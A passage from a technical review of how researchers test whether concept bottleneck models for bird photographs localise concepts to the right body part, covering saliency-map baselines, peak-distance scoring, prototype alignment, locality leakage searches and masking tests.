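Some failures also came from how researchers ran the check. Binder and colleagues report that integrated gradients pass if one keeps the sign of each attribution, and they cite evidence that other failures depend on the task.

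Their most useful argument for concept maps is that if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain water, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the water blank in both cases. In a CBM, all 112 concept scores share the same lower layers, so their maps should have many blank areas in common. A bird-shaped map may thus accurately show what the network responds to but reveal little about "white tail" in particular.

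### How much depends on the baseline and the rule

Integrated gradients assigns an attribution of exactly zero to any pixel that equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, the map for a perfect detector of "black wing" would therefore give zero attribution to the blackest pixels of the wing and favour lighter areas. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for their wing-pattern maps, which avoids this problem. Sundararajan and colleagues consider both kinds of baseline acceptable, but say that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

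They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four new versions. These results do not determine which baseline to use.

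Even with the same baseline, two defensible methods can disagree. For example, a score for white underparts might equal the lower of two readings, 1 from the belly and 3 from the breast, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the belly. A method that switches the two parts on in every possible order and averages the results gives each part half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function as an example, say that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They also demonstrate a weakness of LRP, which can give different maps for two networks that produce the same output for every input.

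The choice of LRP rule may account for some of what Furby and colleagues saw. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) applied the α1β0 rule to VGG-16 and found that the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. Because the rule passes relevance back only through positive contributions, each layer mixes the relevance a little more. After enough layers, the choice of output hardly affects the pattern at the pixels and can change little more than the sign of the whole map.

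This problem would produce similar maps for different concepts and reversed maps for absent ones. A predictor that recognises the species and looks up all its attributes would probably produce them too. Furby and colleagues used α1β0 only in the seven convolutional layers nearest the pixels, and used LRP-ε and LRP-0 in the layers above, so the problem probably affects their maps less than those of Sixt and colleagues.

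One comparison in their paper supports their reading. They measured the distance from each map's highest point to the annotated part. Plain gradients, which don't have this mixing problem, did about as badly as LRP. With integrated gradients, the highest point was about a third further away on the same model and photographs.

### A map is not a measured response

Suppose that a map does reflect the predictor. It still doesn't tell us what would happen to the score if someone repainted the tail. The two-number predictor from earlier, with t = b = 0.5, makes the difference visible:

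| | Tail | Belly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in score when the part is painted black | 0 | 0.5 |

The white baseline does not follow the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to start from an image with a score near zero. The black baseline does, but it still assigns a quarter of the credit to the tail, even though painting the tail black does not change the score, because the belly alone is enough to keep it at its maximum.

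Real maps have further ambiguities. To predict the colour of a tail, a network first has to find the tail, and the outline of the body may help it do so. A predictor that uses the outline would have a diffuse map and would not be strictly local, but repainting the tail would still change its score in the right direction. Researchers also usually rescale each map so that its strongest pixel has full colour, which makes a score that barely responds to anything look as sensitive as one that responds strongly.

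Measured responses also have problems. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop after an edit simply because the network has never seen such an image in training. They turned to axioms because none of the empirical tests they considered could distinguish errors of the model from errors of the attribution method or the effects of an unnatural image.

### What maps can still establish

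Gradient maps can disprove strict locality. If a pixel on the head has a non-zero gradient for "white tail", changing that pixel slightly will change the score, so the score doesn't depend on the tail alone. Integrated gradients give a weaker guarantee, because the score may depend on the pixel only somewhere on the path between the baseline and the photograph. But in a network whose receptive field covers the whole image, nearly every pixel is likely to have some small effect, so finding an effect outside the tail mostly confirms what the architecture already suggests. The size of that effect relative to the tail's own matters more, and it is hard to judge by eye from a rescaled map.

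Saliency maps are more informative when compared across concepts. If one method gives clearly different maps for two concepts of the same predictor, the predictor treats the concepts differently. If the maps are the same, the method may produce the same map whatever the output, which is worth checking, as Sixt and colleagues did with the cat and the spaniel.

Maps can also help researchers choose what to test. The eye may be bright in the maps of Furby and colleagues because the predictors identify the species from the head, or only because an eye is a small dark spot with a sharp edge. Covering the eye and recording which scores change would help to decide between these explanations. As a next step, Furby and colleagues recommend removing concepts from the image and measuring the effect on the concept scores and the predicted class.

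## Scoring a concept's peak against the annotated part

Scoring a saliency map leaves less room for disagreement than judging by eye whether it "covers the whole bird". For each concept in a photograph, researchers find the map's highest point (the *peak*) and measure its distance from the keypoint of the part named in the concept. Repeating this over thousands of photographs gives the share of peaks that are in the right place.

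### Two ways to count a hit

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the *pointing game* in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, for networks that recognise everyday objects. For a photograph known to contain, say, a chair, they made the map for "chair" and looked only at its peak. They counted a hit if the peak fell on a chair and a miss otherwise. Accuracy for a category is hits / (hits + misses), and the overall score is the average across categories. They allowed a 15-pixel margin around each object because some methods produce maps only seven cells across.

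The game scores only the position of the peak, not whether the network recognised the chair. One of their failures looks a lot like the bird problem, with a map for a sink peaking on the faucet. They attributed this to the two objects so often appearing together.

The pointing game needs an outline of the object or a box around it, and CUB has neither for bird parts. Furby and colleagues therefore compared their saliency methods by average distance, in what they call a "distance pointing game". With layer-wise relevance propagation, the average distance was around 100 pixels on images 299 pixels wide.

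The *percentage of correct keypoints* (PCK) turns distances back into hits and misses. It comes from research on locating body parts, and *Semi-supervised Keypoint Localization* (2021) credits it to a 2013 paper by Yang and Ramanan. A predicted point counts as correct if it lies within α × L of the true one, where L is the longer side of the box around the animal and α is a fraction that the researcher chooses. In a locality test, the concept's peak takes the place of the predicted point. For N peaks at distances dᵢ from their keypoints,

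PCK(α) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[dᵢ < α × L]

Saralajew and colleagues use α = 0.15. They describe this as a fraction of the diagonal of the bird's box, but their formula divides by 224, the width of the input image, and they give the tolerance as about 34 pixels. They crop each photograph around the bird before resizing it, so 224 pixels is roughly the longer side of the box, which is the length the usual definition uses. The diagonal of a 224-pixel square is 317 pixels, so using the diagonal would have given a tolerance of about 48 pixels.

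### One photograph in pixels, and what chance would score

Suppose a cropped photograph is 224 pixels wide and high, and the belly keypoint is at (120, 130), measured from the top left. One model's map for "white belly" peaks on the head, at (88, 64). This is 32 pixels left of the keypoint and 66 pixels above it, so the distance is √(32² + 66²) ≈ 73 pixels. Divided by the image width, that is 0.33, which is a miss at a threshold of 0.15. Another model's map peaks at (104, 112). Its distance is √(16² + 18²) ≈ 24 pixels, or 0.11 of the width, which is a hit.

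A score like this means little unless it is compared with chance. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a randomly placed peak would hit at most about that often, and less often for a part near the edge. If the peak has to be the centre of one of the 33-pixel patches that Saralajew and colleagues use, the figure is closer to 10%, because those centres can't reach the edges.

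A peak that always sits in the middle of the image is a tougher comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that it scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC07, where objects are often large and central, and 27.7% on COCO, where scenes are more crowded. Their best method reached 85.1% and 53.8%. On cropped birds, a central peak would probably miss most beaks and tails but do well on parts that tend to be in the middle, such as the wing. Neither of the two large bird tests below lists a central-peak score next to its main results, though one would be easy to compute.

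Chance also gives a baseline for the 100-pixel distance that Furby and colleagues report. Two random points in a square 299 pixels on a side are on average about 156 pixels apart, and a random point is on average about 114 pixels from the centre. Real keypoints are probably closer to the centre on average, since people tend to photograph birds in the middle of the frame. So their maps may have located the parts no better than always guessing the centre of the image would have.

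Papers also use different tolerances. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* counts a hit only if the peak is within one patch of the keypoint on a 32 by 32 grid. A random peak would score below 1%, so the 8.0% for its maps without keypoint training is low but still more than eight times chance.

### Eight networks and a 90-pixel box

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of ordinary CBMs in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. In their opening example, a standard CBM gives "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% for a photograph of a bird, but the concept's map peaks on the bird's underside. After they removed the head from the image, the probability was still 82.7%.

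Huang and colleagues made the maps with Grad-CAM++. The last layer of an image network is a coarse grid that holds a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. Methods like Grad-CAM++ estimate how strongly each channel raises the concept's score, then use these estimates as weights to sum the channels at each position. The result is a small map that can be enlarged to the size of the photograph. Huang and colleagues compared several such methods and chose Grad-CAM++ because it performed best, which should favour the older models if anything.

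The scoring then has four steps:

1. Crop the photograph to the bird's box and resize it, so that all birds are about the same size.
2. Enlarge the concept's map to the size of the image and find its peak.
3. Draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels centred on the peak.
4. Count a hit if the annotated part is inside the box.

They average the hits over all images that contain the concept, then over all concepts that belong to a part, and call the result the concept trustworthiness score. The box comes from *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), an earlier paper with the same first author, which used it to check whether a learned detector landed on the same body part across photographs.

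The table gives the scores in percent. A post-hoc CBM adds the concept layer to an already trained network. The last two columns are for the model that Huang and colleagues designed.

| Network | Standard CBM | Post-hoc CBM | Prototype model | Prototype model with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22.6 | 34.1 | 44.6 | 62.8 |
| ResNet34 | 21.1 | 36.9 | 43.2 | 70.5 |
| ResNet152 | 18.9 | 40.1 | 47.2 | 67.6 |
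| DenseNet121 | 24.6 | 46.4 | 45.9 | 70.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 26.2 | 40.5 | 45.1 | 65.4 |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 16.2 | 34.7 | 47.2 |
| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 10.7 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| Swin-S | 11.7 | 12.7 | 30.2 | 42.4 |

They also tested two other existing designs. "Hard" CBMs, which pass on yes-or-no values instead of probabilities, scored between 10.4 and 28.1. Label-free CBMs, which get their concepts from a language model instead of annotators, scored between 12.0 and 32.3.

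These scores are low. If the images are 224 pixels wide, as is usual for these networks, the 90-pixel box covers 16% of the image, and a random peak would score at most 16%. On the last three networks, which are vision transformers, the standard CBM scored no higher than that. With Swin-S, the standard CBM had its highest species accuracy, 81.5%, and its lowest location score.

Huang and colleagues conclude that most concepts the standard CBM learns are not trustworthy, but the average score doesn't quite show this. A score of 20% means that most peaks miss the annotated part, but it could be that a fifth of the concepts always hit their part, or that every concept hits its part in a fifth of the photographs.

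A low score can also result from the map, since a deep feature at the belly's position may carry information from the head. The 2022 paper points out that grid positions match places in the photograph in early layers, but that this match can be lost in deep layers.

### Training the features to line up

Huang and colleagues blame the low scores on average pooling. A standard CBM predicts every concept from one list of features averaged over all grid positions, which mixes the throat's features with those of the tail and the branch. Their model instead compares every grid position with 2,000 learned *prototypes*, short lists of numbers meant to represent parts of objects. Each prototype's highest similarity becomes its activation, and a linear layer predicts the concepts from these activations.

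They compute a concept's map by averaging the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest positive weights for that concept. This change alone raised the average score across the eight networks from 18.9 for the standard CBM to 40.7.

They then added three training penalties, none of which uses keypoints:

- Cross-layer alignment compares how similar each pair of positions is in the last layer with how similar the same pair is in an early layer, and penalises differences. If two spots look alike early on, they should look alike at the end. The average score rose to 45.2.
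- Prediction alignment takes the centre of each concept's map. It pulls together the centres of concepts that share a part, such as "white belly" and "striped belly", and pushes apart those of concepts on different parts. The average rose to 55.2.
- Cross-image alignment flips or rotates the photograph and requires the features to flip or rotate with it. The average rose to 59.1.

Species accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly, and it was within about one point of an ordinary network without concepts.

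This gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. The standard CBM's maps come from Grad-CAM++ and the new model's come from its prototypes, so the comparison changes the mapping method as well as the model. The second penalty, which brought the largest gain of the three, also acts directly on the maps that the benchmark scores. It gives the model part of an annotator's knowledge (which concepts belong together), but not the location of the belly.

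Huang and colleagues also blanked out the part that each group of concepts refers to and measured concept accuracy again. The model with all three penalties and the prototype model without them had been about equally accurate on intact photographs, but accuracy fell much more in the model with the penalties. So the penalties changed what the predictions rely on as well as where the maps peak.

### Peaks that can be traced exactly

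Saralajew and colleagues avoided unreliable maps by testing their BagNet model with 33-pixel patches, in which each concept score comes from a single patch. The peak is that patch's position on the model's grid, so they could find it without a saliency method.

The model was trained only on concept labels, without keypoints, so a peak can land on the belly only if belly patches were the best predictors of the belly labels. The experiment compared the peaks from a version trained on class-level labels with those from a version trained on instance-level labels.

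Besides filtering for visibility and certainty, they scored an image-concept pair only if the concept was present and the model predicted it. This left about 68,000 pairs for the class-level version and 77,000 for the other. The table gives the share of peaks within 34 pixels of the keypoint.

| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
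| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All concepts | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The overall averages are close together, but they hide large differences between body parts. With class-level labels, the model was over four times as likely to locate a head concept correctly as a body concept. With instance-level labels, it was 1.3 times as likely. In both versions, tail and leg concepts scored no better than the roughly 10% that a random patch could reach. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that these parts are too small and too far from the middle of the bird for the grid, whose positions are 8 pixels apart.

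They also varied the tolerance. At α = 0.50, both versions score 0.946. They interpret this as a sign that the peaks are at least on the bird. But that tolerance is 112 pixels, half the image width, so a peak fixed at the centre would pass for any keypoint that isn't in a corner of the image.

The version with the worse-placed peaks had the higher concept accuracy. It was trained on class-level labels and agreed with them on 90.4% of pairs, while the other version agreed with its own instance-level labels on 74.8%. Noisier labels alone don't explain the gap, because the class-level version still reached 80.0% when Saralajew and colleagues scored it on the instance-level labels.

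### The head in place of other parts

With class-level labels, the peaks for body, wing and tail concepts were mostly on the head. Saralajew and colleagues show the patches that activate a few concepts most strongly. These were often patches of the head, even for concepts unrelated to the head.

This can happen because the model's score for a concept such as "white belly" is the highest value among all the patches in a photograph, so the correction after a mistake in training goes mainly to the patch that produced that value. Over many photographs, the model learns to give the highest values to the kind of patch that best predicts the label. With class-level labels, that may be a distinctive patch of head, such as an eye stripe that only one species has, because it matches the species' label whenever it is visible, while a patch of belly in shadow sometimes does not.

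Instance-level labels weaken this shortcut because they differ between photographs of the same species. If the worker marked the belly as white in one photograph and not in another, the eye stripe can't predict both answers, and belly patches become more useful. Some of the shortcut remains, though, because most birds of a species look alike.

Peaks may fall on the head because it helps identify the species, or because heads are sharp and rarely hidden. The second explanation applies equally to both sets of labels, so it doesn't by itself explain why the body score rose from 0.18 to 0.46 when only the labels changed. An occlusion test in the same audit also found that blurring the head changes this model's scores far more than blurring other parts.

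The high score for head concepts should be treated with some caution because the head keypoints are close together. Seven of CUB's 15 keypoints are on or next to the head (the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and both eyes), so one peak near the eye can count as a hit for several of them. A model that used the eye region for every concept would score well on "black crown" and "white throat" without using the crown or the throat.

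Saralajew and colleagues used a stricter test that compares a peak's distances to two parts instead of relying on a fixed distance. They took pairs of concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as "white throat" and "white belly". A peak passes if it is closer to its own part than to the other part. If both peaks are on the face, the throat concept passes because the throat is nearer than the belly, and the belly concept fails for the same reason. When both concepts in each pair are tested, a model that always uses the head therefore gets half of the comparisons right, the same as guessing.

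The version trained on class-level labels scored 0.519, so its peaks barely distinguish a white belly from a white throat. The instance-level version did better, at 0.569, but still failed more than four comparisons in ten, which makes its body score of 0.46 less impressive.

### Which cases the scores leave out

The filters in the 2026 test leave out hidden parts and false alarms, though false alarms are where it would be most useful to see what the model mistook for a white belly, for example. Including both kinds of cases would probably make the peaks look less accurate. The filters also select somewhat different pairs for the two versions, because the versions predict different concepts as present.

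Saralajew and colleagues excluded standard CBMs and CEMs because their features draw on the whole image and don't give comparable maps. The exact results therefore apply to a model that its designers built for the audit and don't propose for use, while the results for ordinary CBMs rest on the approximate maps of Huang and colleagues. It is somewhat reassuring that two such different methods both found most peaks away from the named part, one for non-head concepts and the other for concepts in general.

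Keypoints are also a crude target for large parts. Guo and Farrell (2018), in *Aligned to the Object, not to the Image*, trained a network to find the keypoints themselves. It did worst on wings and legs, locating the left leg in only 80.2% of photographs, compared with 96.8% for the beak. They argue that a single point is a poor way to mark a wing, which is flat and covers a large area, and that even the five people who annotated each photograph struggled to agree on where to click. If a wing is 100 pixels long, a peak on its tip is about 50 pixels from the middle and counts as a miss, while a peak on the flank, 30 pixels below the middle of the wing, counts as a hit. Some of the misses for wings and tails are probably peaks that landed on the part but too far from its keypoint.

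Finally, a peak shows where the highest value is, but not how much the score depends on it. Suppose the patch-limited model gives "white belly" a similarity of 0.64 at the head and 0.62 at the belly. The peak is on the head, so the test records a miss. But if someone covered the head, the peak would move to the belly and the score would fall only to 0.62.

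## Changing the image outside the concept's part

An experimenter can measure how much a "white tail" score depends on the rest of the image by leaving the tail alone and changing the rest. Raman and colleagues use two tests of this kind, which keep the concept's true value and change something else. *Locality leakage*, introduced in the 2023 workshop paper, searches for the most damaging change to the pixels outside the concept's region. *Locality intervention*, added in the full version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, replaces the whole image with another that has the same label.

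The names "locality leakage" and "locality intervention" are easy to confuse with other terms. Locality leakage measures how much pixels outside the concept's part can change its score, whereas concept leakage refers to how much extra information the score carries. Locality intervention is unrelated to interventions in which people correct concept scores.

### A search that freezes the part

For an image x and k concepts, locality leakage is

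(1/k) · Σⱼ max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

where the maximum is over all images x′ that match x at every pixel of Lⱼ(x), the local region of concept j. The scores are probabilities, so the result lies between 0 and 1. At 0, no outside change can move any score. At 1, some outside change can push every score from one extreme to the other.

Nobody can try every possible x′, so Raman and colleagues search with projected gradient ascent, which is projected gradient descent with the sign reversed:

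1. Compute how the concept's score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
2. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that takes the score further from its original value.
3. Reset the pixels in the local region to their original values. This is the "projection", because it brings the image back into the permitted set.
4. Repeat, and record how far the score has moved.

They run the search separately for each concept, since each has its own region, and average the results. The search may not reach the true maximum, so the leakage it finds is a lower bound.

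Suppose an invented image has a square in its left half and a triangle in its right half, and the concept is "square on the left". To keep the arithmetic short, let one number describe the left half, with a = 1 for a square and a = 0 for a triangle. Two pixels, p and q, make up the right half. A triangle there fills only q, and a square fills only p. The predictor's raw score is

z = 8a − 4 − 8(p + q − 1)

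In every ordinary image, exactly one of p and q is filled, so the last term is zero. The raw score is then 4 for a square on the left and −4 for a triangle, which the sigmoid turns into 0.98 and 0.02. This predictor is always right, and replacing the triangle on the right with a square does not change its output.

The search starts at a = 1, p = 0, q = 1. Raising p, raising q or lowering a would each lower the score. But q is already at its maximum of 1, and step 3 keeps resetting a, so only p moves:

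| p | Raw score | "Square on the left" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −4 | 0.02 |

The final image still has a square on the left, but both pixels in the right half are now filled, which is neither a square nor a triangle. The score has changed by 0.96. If the predictor of "square on the right" ignores the left half, its score changes by 0, and the locality leakage for this image is the average of the two changes, 0.48.

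Because leakage is an average, it is hard to tell from a value of 0.4 how many predictions are wrong. Raman and colleagues describe this value as being able to change predictions in 40% of cases, but the average would be the same if every score fell from 0.95 to 0.55, and then no prediction would cross 0.5.

### Shapes that offer no shortcut

Raman and colleagues applied the unrestricted search only to their synthetic images, because it can change a photograph so much that it no longer looks like a photograph. The synthetic images show squares and triangles on a white background, with one shape in each of several fixed positions.

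The images come in versions with 1, 2, 4 or 8 labelled shapes. The 1-shape version also has an unlabelled second shape on the right, which serves as noise. The training sets are small, with 256 or 1,024 images.

Because the shapes are independent, a predictor that used the right-hand shape to predict the left-hand one would be correct about half the time. Coincidences in a small training set wouldn't help much, since two independent shapes would match in about 50% of 256 images, give or take 3 percentage points. A predictor that is nearly always right on new images must therefore be using the correct position. High accuracy doesn't show this for bird photographs, because one part of a bird often predicts another.

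The concept predictors were convolutional networks with three to seven layers. Raman and colleagues trained them for 50 passes over the data and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

### Perfect accuracy and high leakage

All the networks in the workshop paper reached 100% concept accuracy on both training and test images. Yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 at every depth, and above 0.9 with seven layers. On the two-shape images, the seven-layer network had a leakage of 1.00 in all three runs. Leakage was the same when Raman and colleagues trained the concept predictor independently, so pressure from the class label can't be the cause. CEMs and ProbCBMs also had high leakage.

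Leakage also increased with the number of shapes, mainly in the shallower networks. With eight shapes, leakage was high at every depth. When Raman and colleagues added random noise to the images, the number of shapes no longer made much difference, but deeper networks still leaked more.

In the main experiment the deeper networks were also wider, with layer widths growing from 64 to 512, so either depth or width could have increased leakage. Raman and colleagues therefore built networks of different depths that all had about 2.68 million parameters, which required narrower layers in the deeper ones. Leakage still rose with depth. It also rose with depth when they kept the receptive field constant, with the largest jump between six layers (below 0.8) and seven (1.0), so a growing receptive field is not the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't show whether a small receptive field would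 prevent leakage, because keeping the field constant is different from keeping it small.

It isn't clear why depth has this effect. Raman and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may be better at memorising spurious correlations, as earlier research had found for large models. That explanation is odd because the images were designed to have no such correlations.

The invented predictor suggests another explanation, which they did not test. Its dependence on p and q cancels out in every training image, so training never penalises it. A real network's input image has thousands of pixels outside the concept's part, and their effects can add up. If 10,000 pixels can each lower the raw score by 0.001, together they can lower it by 10, enough to take the final score from 0.98 to below 0.01. A deeper network may have more ways to pick up dependences that never matter in training.

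Raman and colleagues conclude that widening a network may be better than deepening it if one cares about locality. Their results for fully connected networks don't support this as a general rule. In these networks each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, so the first layer takes in the whole image at once. Raman gives the following leakage for the 1-, 2- and 3-layer versions:

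| Hidden layers | 5 units per layer | 10 units per layer | 15 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.97 |

With one hidden layer, the wider networks leak more. With two, there is no trend with width, and with three, the networks of middle width leak least. Adding layers doesn't consistently raise leakage. The workshop paper suggests that very narrow layers compress the information passing through them.

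The figures also vary widely across runs, with a standard deviation as high as 0.32, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The full paper has a revised table, in which the one-layer networks show the same rise (0.63, 0.80 and 0.97) and the two-layer network with 10 units drops from 0.61 to 0.47. Both tables show substantial leakage in every network, but they firmly support little else.

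### Attempts to train the leakage away

Raman and colleagues used a seven-layer network on the 1-shape images to test whether networks pick up these dependences late in training, in which case stopping earlier should help. Accuracy and leakage rose together, and accuracy was never high while leakage was low. Leakage dipped slightly at 50 passes, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had a similar result. Of the penalties tested on the two-shape images (0.0004, 0.004 and 0.04), the stronger ones reduced leakage but also reduced accuracy.

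Adversarial training seems a more natural remedy, because it exposes the network to damaging changes while it learns. Raman and colleagues shifted each training image slightly in the direction that would raise the loss fastest and penalised the model if its prediction changed. None of the settings they tried reduced leakage, which rose in shallow networks and stayed at 0.8 or higher in deep ones.

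This is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it appears. The steps were small, while the later search could change the outside pixels without limit, so the networks were never trained against anything like the changes in the test. The penalty also compares the predicted *classes* of the two images, not their concept scores. Raman and colleagues describe the class label both as whether the image contains a square and as the same for every image. If the label is constant, the model could satisfy the penalty by ignoring its concepts, and the concept scores could still change. A fairer test would penalize changes in the concept scores and use larger image changes confined to the outside region.

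They also tried two training methods that other researchers had designed for CBMs. One first trains the concept predictor alone, then the whole model at a lower learning rate. The other gives extra weight to images in which only one of two usually paired concepts is present. Neither lowered leakage on the synthetic images. This is unsurprising for the second method, because the shapes in those images have no usual pairs.

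The most promising result came from pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. In the workshop version, Raman reports that pruning alone ruined accuracy before it reduced leakage, but that one more pass of training then gave high accuracy and low leakage. In the full paper, however, pruning helped only when the network was small and the images had few concepts. In larger networks, accuracy fell before leakage did.

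### Would an ordinary image ever trigger it?

Because the search can produce such unnatural images, Raman and colleagues also ran a version with a penalty that keeps everything outside the local region close to white, the background colour. They tested a seven-layer network on two-shape images. Leakage fell as the penalty grew, but some images with only faint marks still had high leakage.

This helps their case by showing that the changes don't have to be garish. But it isn't quite a test on normal images. In the two-shape data, the other half always contains a shape, so a nearly white half is unlike anything in training.

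They distinguish their metric from an adversarial attack, which looks for two nearly identical images with different predictions. They instead want to know whether features outside the concept's part have any influence. But the method is much the same, and neural networks are known to be vulnerable to it. A network could detect the left-hand shape correctly in every normal image and still be vulnerable to such changes in the right half.

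The synthetic networks almost certainly detect the correct shape, because they are right 100% of the time on shapes that nothing else in the image can predict. Their leakage therefore means that something in the right half can override the left-half evidence they normally use to predict "square on the left". They fail the strict definition of locality, but on normal images they behave like predictors that use the correct region.

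How serious this is depends on what might appear in the rest of the picture. Someone trying to manipulate a model's explanation could exploit it, and a watermark or a strange background might trigger it by accident, but it may never affect a birdwatcher with an ordinary photograph.

The test would also be too strict for bird photographs. Even if a predictor worked as intended, finding the tail and reporting its colour, a search with no limit on the change could paint a large white tail in the sky, and the "white tail" score for a dark-tailed bird might well go up. The synthetic images avoid this problem because each concept in them belongs to a fixed position.

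### Swapping in another image with the same label

Locality intervention uses only images from the dataset, so nothing in it is unnatural. For image x and concept j, it looks through the other images x″ in which the concept has the same true value, cⱼ″ = cⱼ, and computes

max |g(x″)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

Raman and colleagues then take the largest value over all concepts. For example, they might compare an image that has a square on the left and a triangle on the right with one that has squares in both places. The score for the left-hand shape should stay the same because that shape hasn't changed.

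The invented predictor gives 0.98 for both images, so its locality intervention is 0, although the search moved its score by 0.96. Similarly, in real networks, locality intervention on the four-shape images fell to 0 once training had covered about 75% of the possible shape combinations, but the search still found high leakage in networks trained on such images. This supports the view that much of the leakage comes from images outside the dataset.

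The metric is closely tied to accuracy. If a predictor is right about a concept in every image, it scores images with the concept at least 0.5 and images without it below 0.5. Two images with the same label can then differ by at most 0.5, however the predictor works. A value near 1 requires at least one confident mistake, which an accuracy test on the same images would also catch.

It also replaces the whole image, so the evidence for the concept changes along with everything outside the region. This may not matter much in simple drawings, where one square looks a lot like another, but it matters more in photographs. Suppose two birds both have white tails, one large and sunlit and the other small and in shade. A good tail detector might give 0.99 for the first and 0.60 for the second. The difference of 0.39 would count against the detector, even though it comes entirely from the tails.

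A predictor that uses the belly's colour instead of the tail's could do better than this. If both birds have bright white bellies, its scores may hardly differ, and it would look more local than the real tail detector. Exposing it would require a white-tailed bird with a dark belly, and such birds may be rare or missing in the dataset. Raman and colleagues don't apply the metric to real photographs, because suitable comparison images are hard to find.

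An edited copy of the photograph, with the same tail but a different belly, would solve both problems. They mention generative image models as a possible way to get the missing combinations.

### Why the older impurity scores missed it

In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) had already proposed two scores for judging whether a concept representation contains more than it should: the *oracle impurity score* (OIS) and the *niche impurity score* (NIS). They cite misleading saliency maps as one possible consequence of impurity, so a reader might expect a pure representation to use the right part of the image.

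Both scores rely on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the OIS, a small helper network tries to predict the true value of concept j from the model's representation of concept i. The AUCs for all pairs (i, j) form a table, π(Ĉ, C). A second table, π(C, C), uses the true value of concept i instead, to show how well the concepts predict one another in the data. The score is the distance between the two tables:

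OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(Ĉ, C) − π(C, C)‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It ranges from 0, when the learned scores reveal as much as the true labels do, to 1.

With two independent shapes, the second table has 1 for each concept predicting itself and 0.5 for each predicting the other. If the learned score for the left shape predicted the right one with an AUC of 0.7, one entry would be 0.2 too high and the OIS would be (2/2) × 0.2 = 0.2. The invented predictor's score for the left shape is 0.98 or 0.02 regardless of the shape on the right, so its entries match the second table exactly.

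The NIS tests for information spread over several scores. For each concept, it leaves out the learned scores that correlate with the concept above some threshold and uses a small network to predict the concept from the rest. It then averages the AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means that the remaining scores predict the concepts no better than guessing.

On the synthetic images, Raman and colleagues found an OIS between 0.05 and 0.10 and an NIS between 0.41 and 0.47. By both measures, the networks were nearly pure at every depth. OIS and NIS missed the differences in locality leakage because they compare predictions with labels on unaltered images. They can detect information about other concepts in a concept's predicted score, but not a sensitivity that never shows up in the test images.

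Raman and colleagues call the two kinds of metric complementary, which seems right. Espinosa Zarlenga is an author of both papers, so this is more a clarification of what purity covers than a dispute between rival groups.

The blind spot is probably worse for birds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the OIS to tolerate correlated concepts, which is sensible when measuring excess information. But as a result, a "white tail" score computed from the belly can get a perfect 0 if bellies and tails always match.

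Newer leakage measures have the same limit. Parisini and colleagues report that their two measures predict how models respond to human corrections much better than the OIS and NIS do. But these too measure only extra information, and the invented predictor carries none. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still presents the OIS and NIS as effective measures of concept quality, but a good result on either doesn't show which pixels produced the concept scores.

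## Hiding the named part and hiding another part

A search for damaging pixels shows how much the rest of an image can change a score, but few real photographs contain such pixels. Covering a whole part of the bird is a simpler experiment. If a "white tail" score depends on the tail, covering the tail should change the score and covering the breast should not.

The experiment compares a *relevant mask*, which covers the concept's own part, with an *irrelevant mask*, which covers a part that does not overlap it. Both are needed. When Huang and colleagues removed the head from a photograph, the score for "grey forehead" fell by only 3.7 percentage points, which suggests that the score depended little on the forehead. But even a large drop would not have been enough to show that the score came from the forehead, because the same mask might also have lowered the scores for legs and tails.

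### Two averages over covered parts

Raman and colleagues turn the comparison into two numbers. Let x₋ⱼ be the image x with every pixel in concept j's local region set to one fixed value, such as 0 for black. For k concepts,

relevant masking = (1/k) · Σⱼ |g(x₋ⱼ)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

irrelevant masking = (1/k) · Σⱼ (1/Sⱼ) · Σⱼ′ |g(x₋ⱼ′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

The inner sum in the second formula runs over the concepts j′ whose region differs from that of concept j, and Sⱼ is the number of these concepts. Both results lie between 0 and 1 and are averaged over images. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a rise in the score counts as much as an equal fall.

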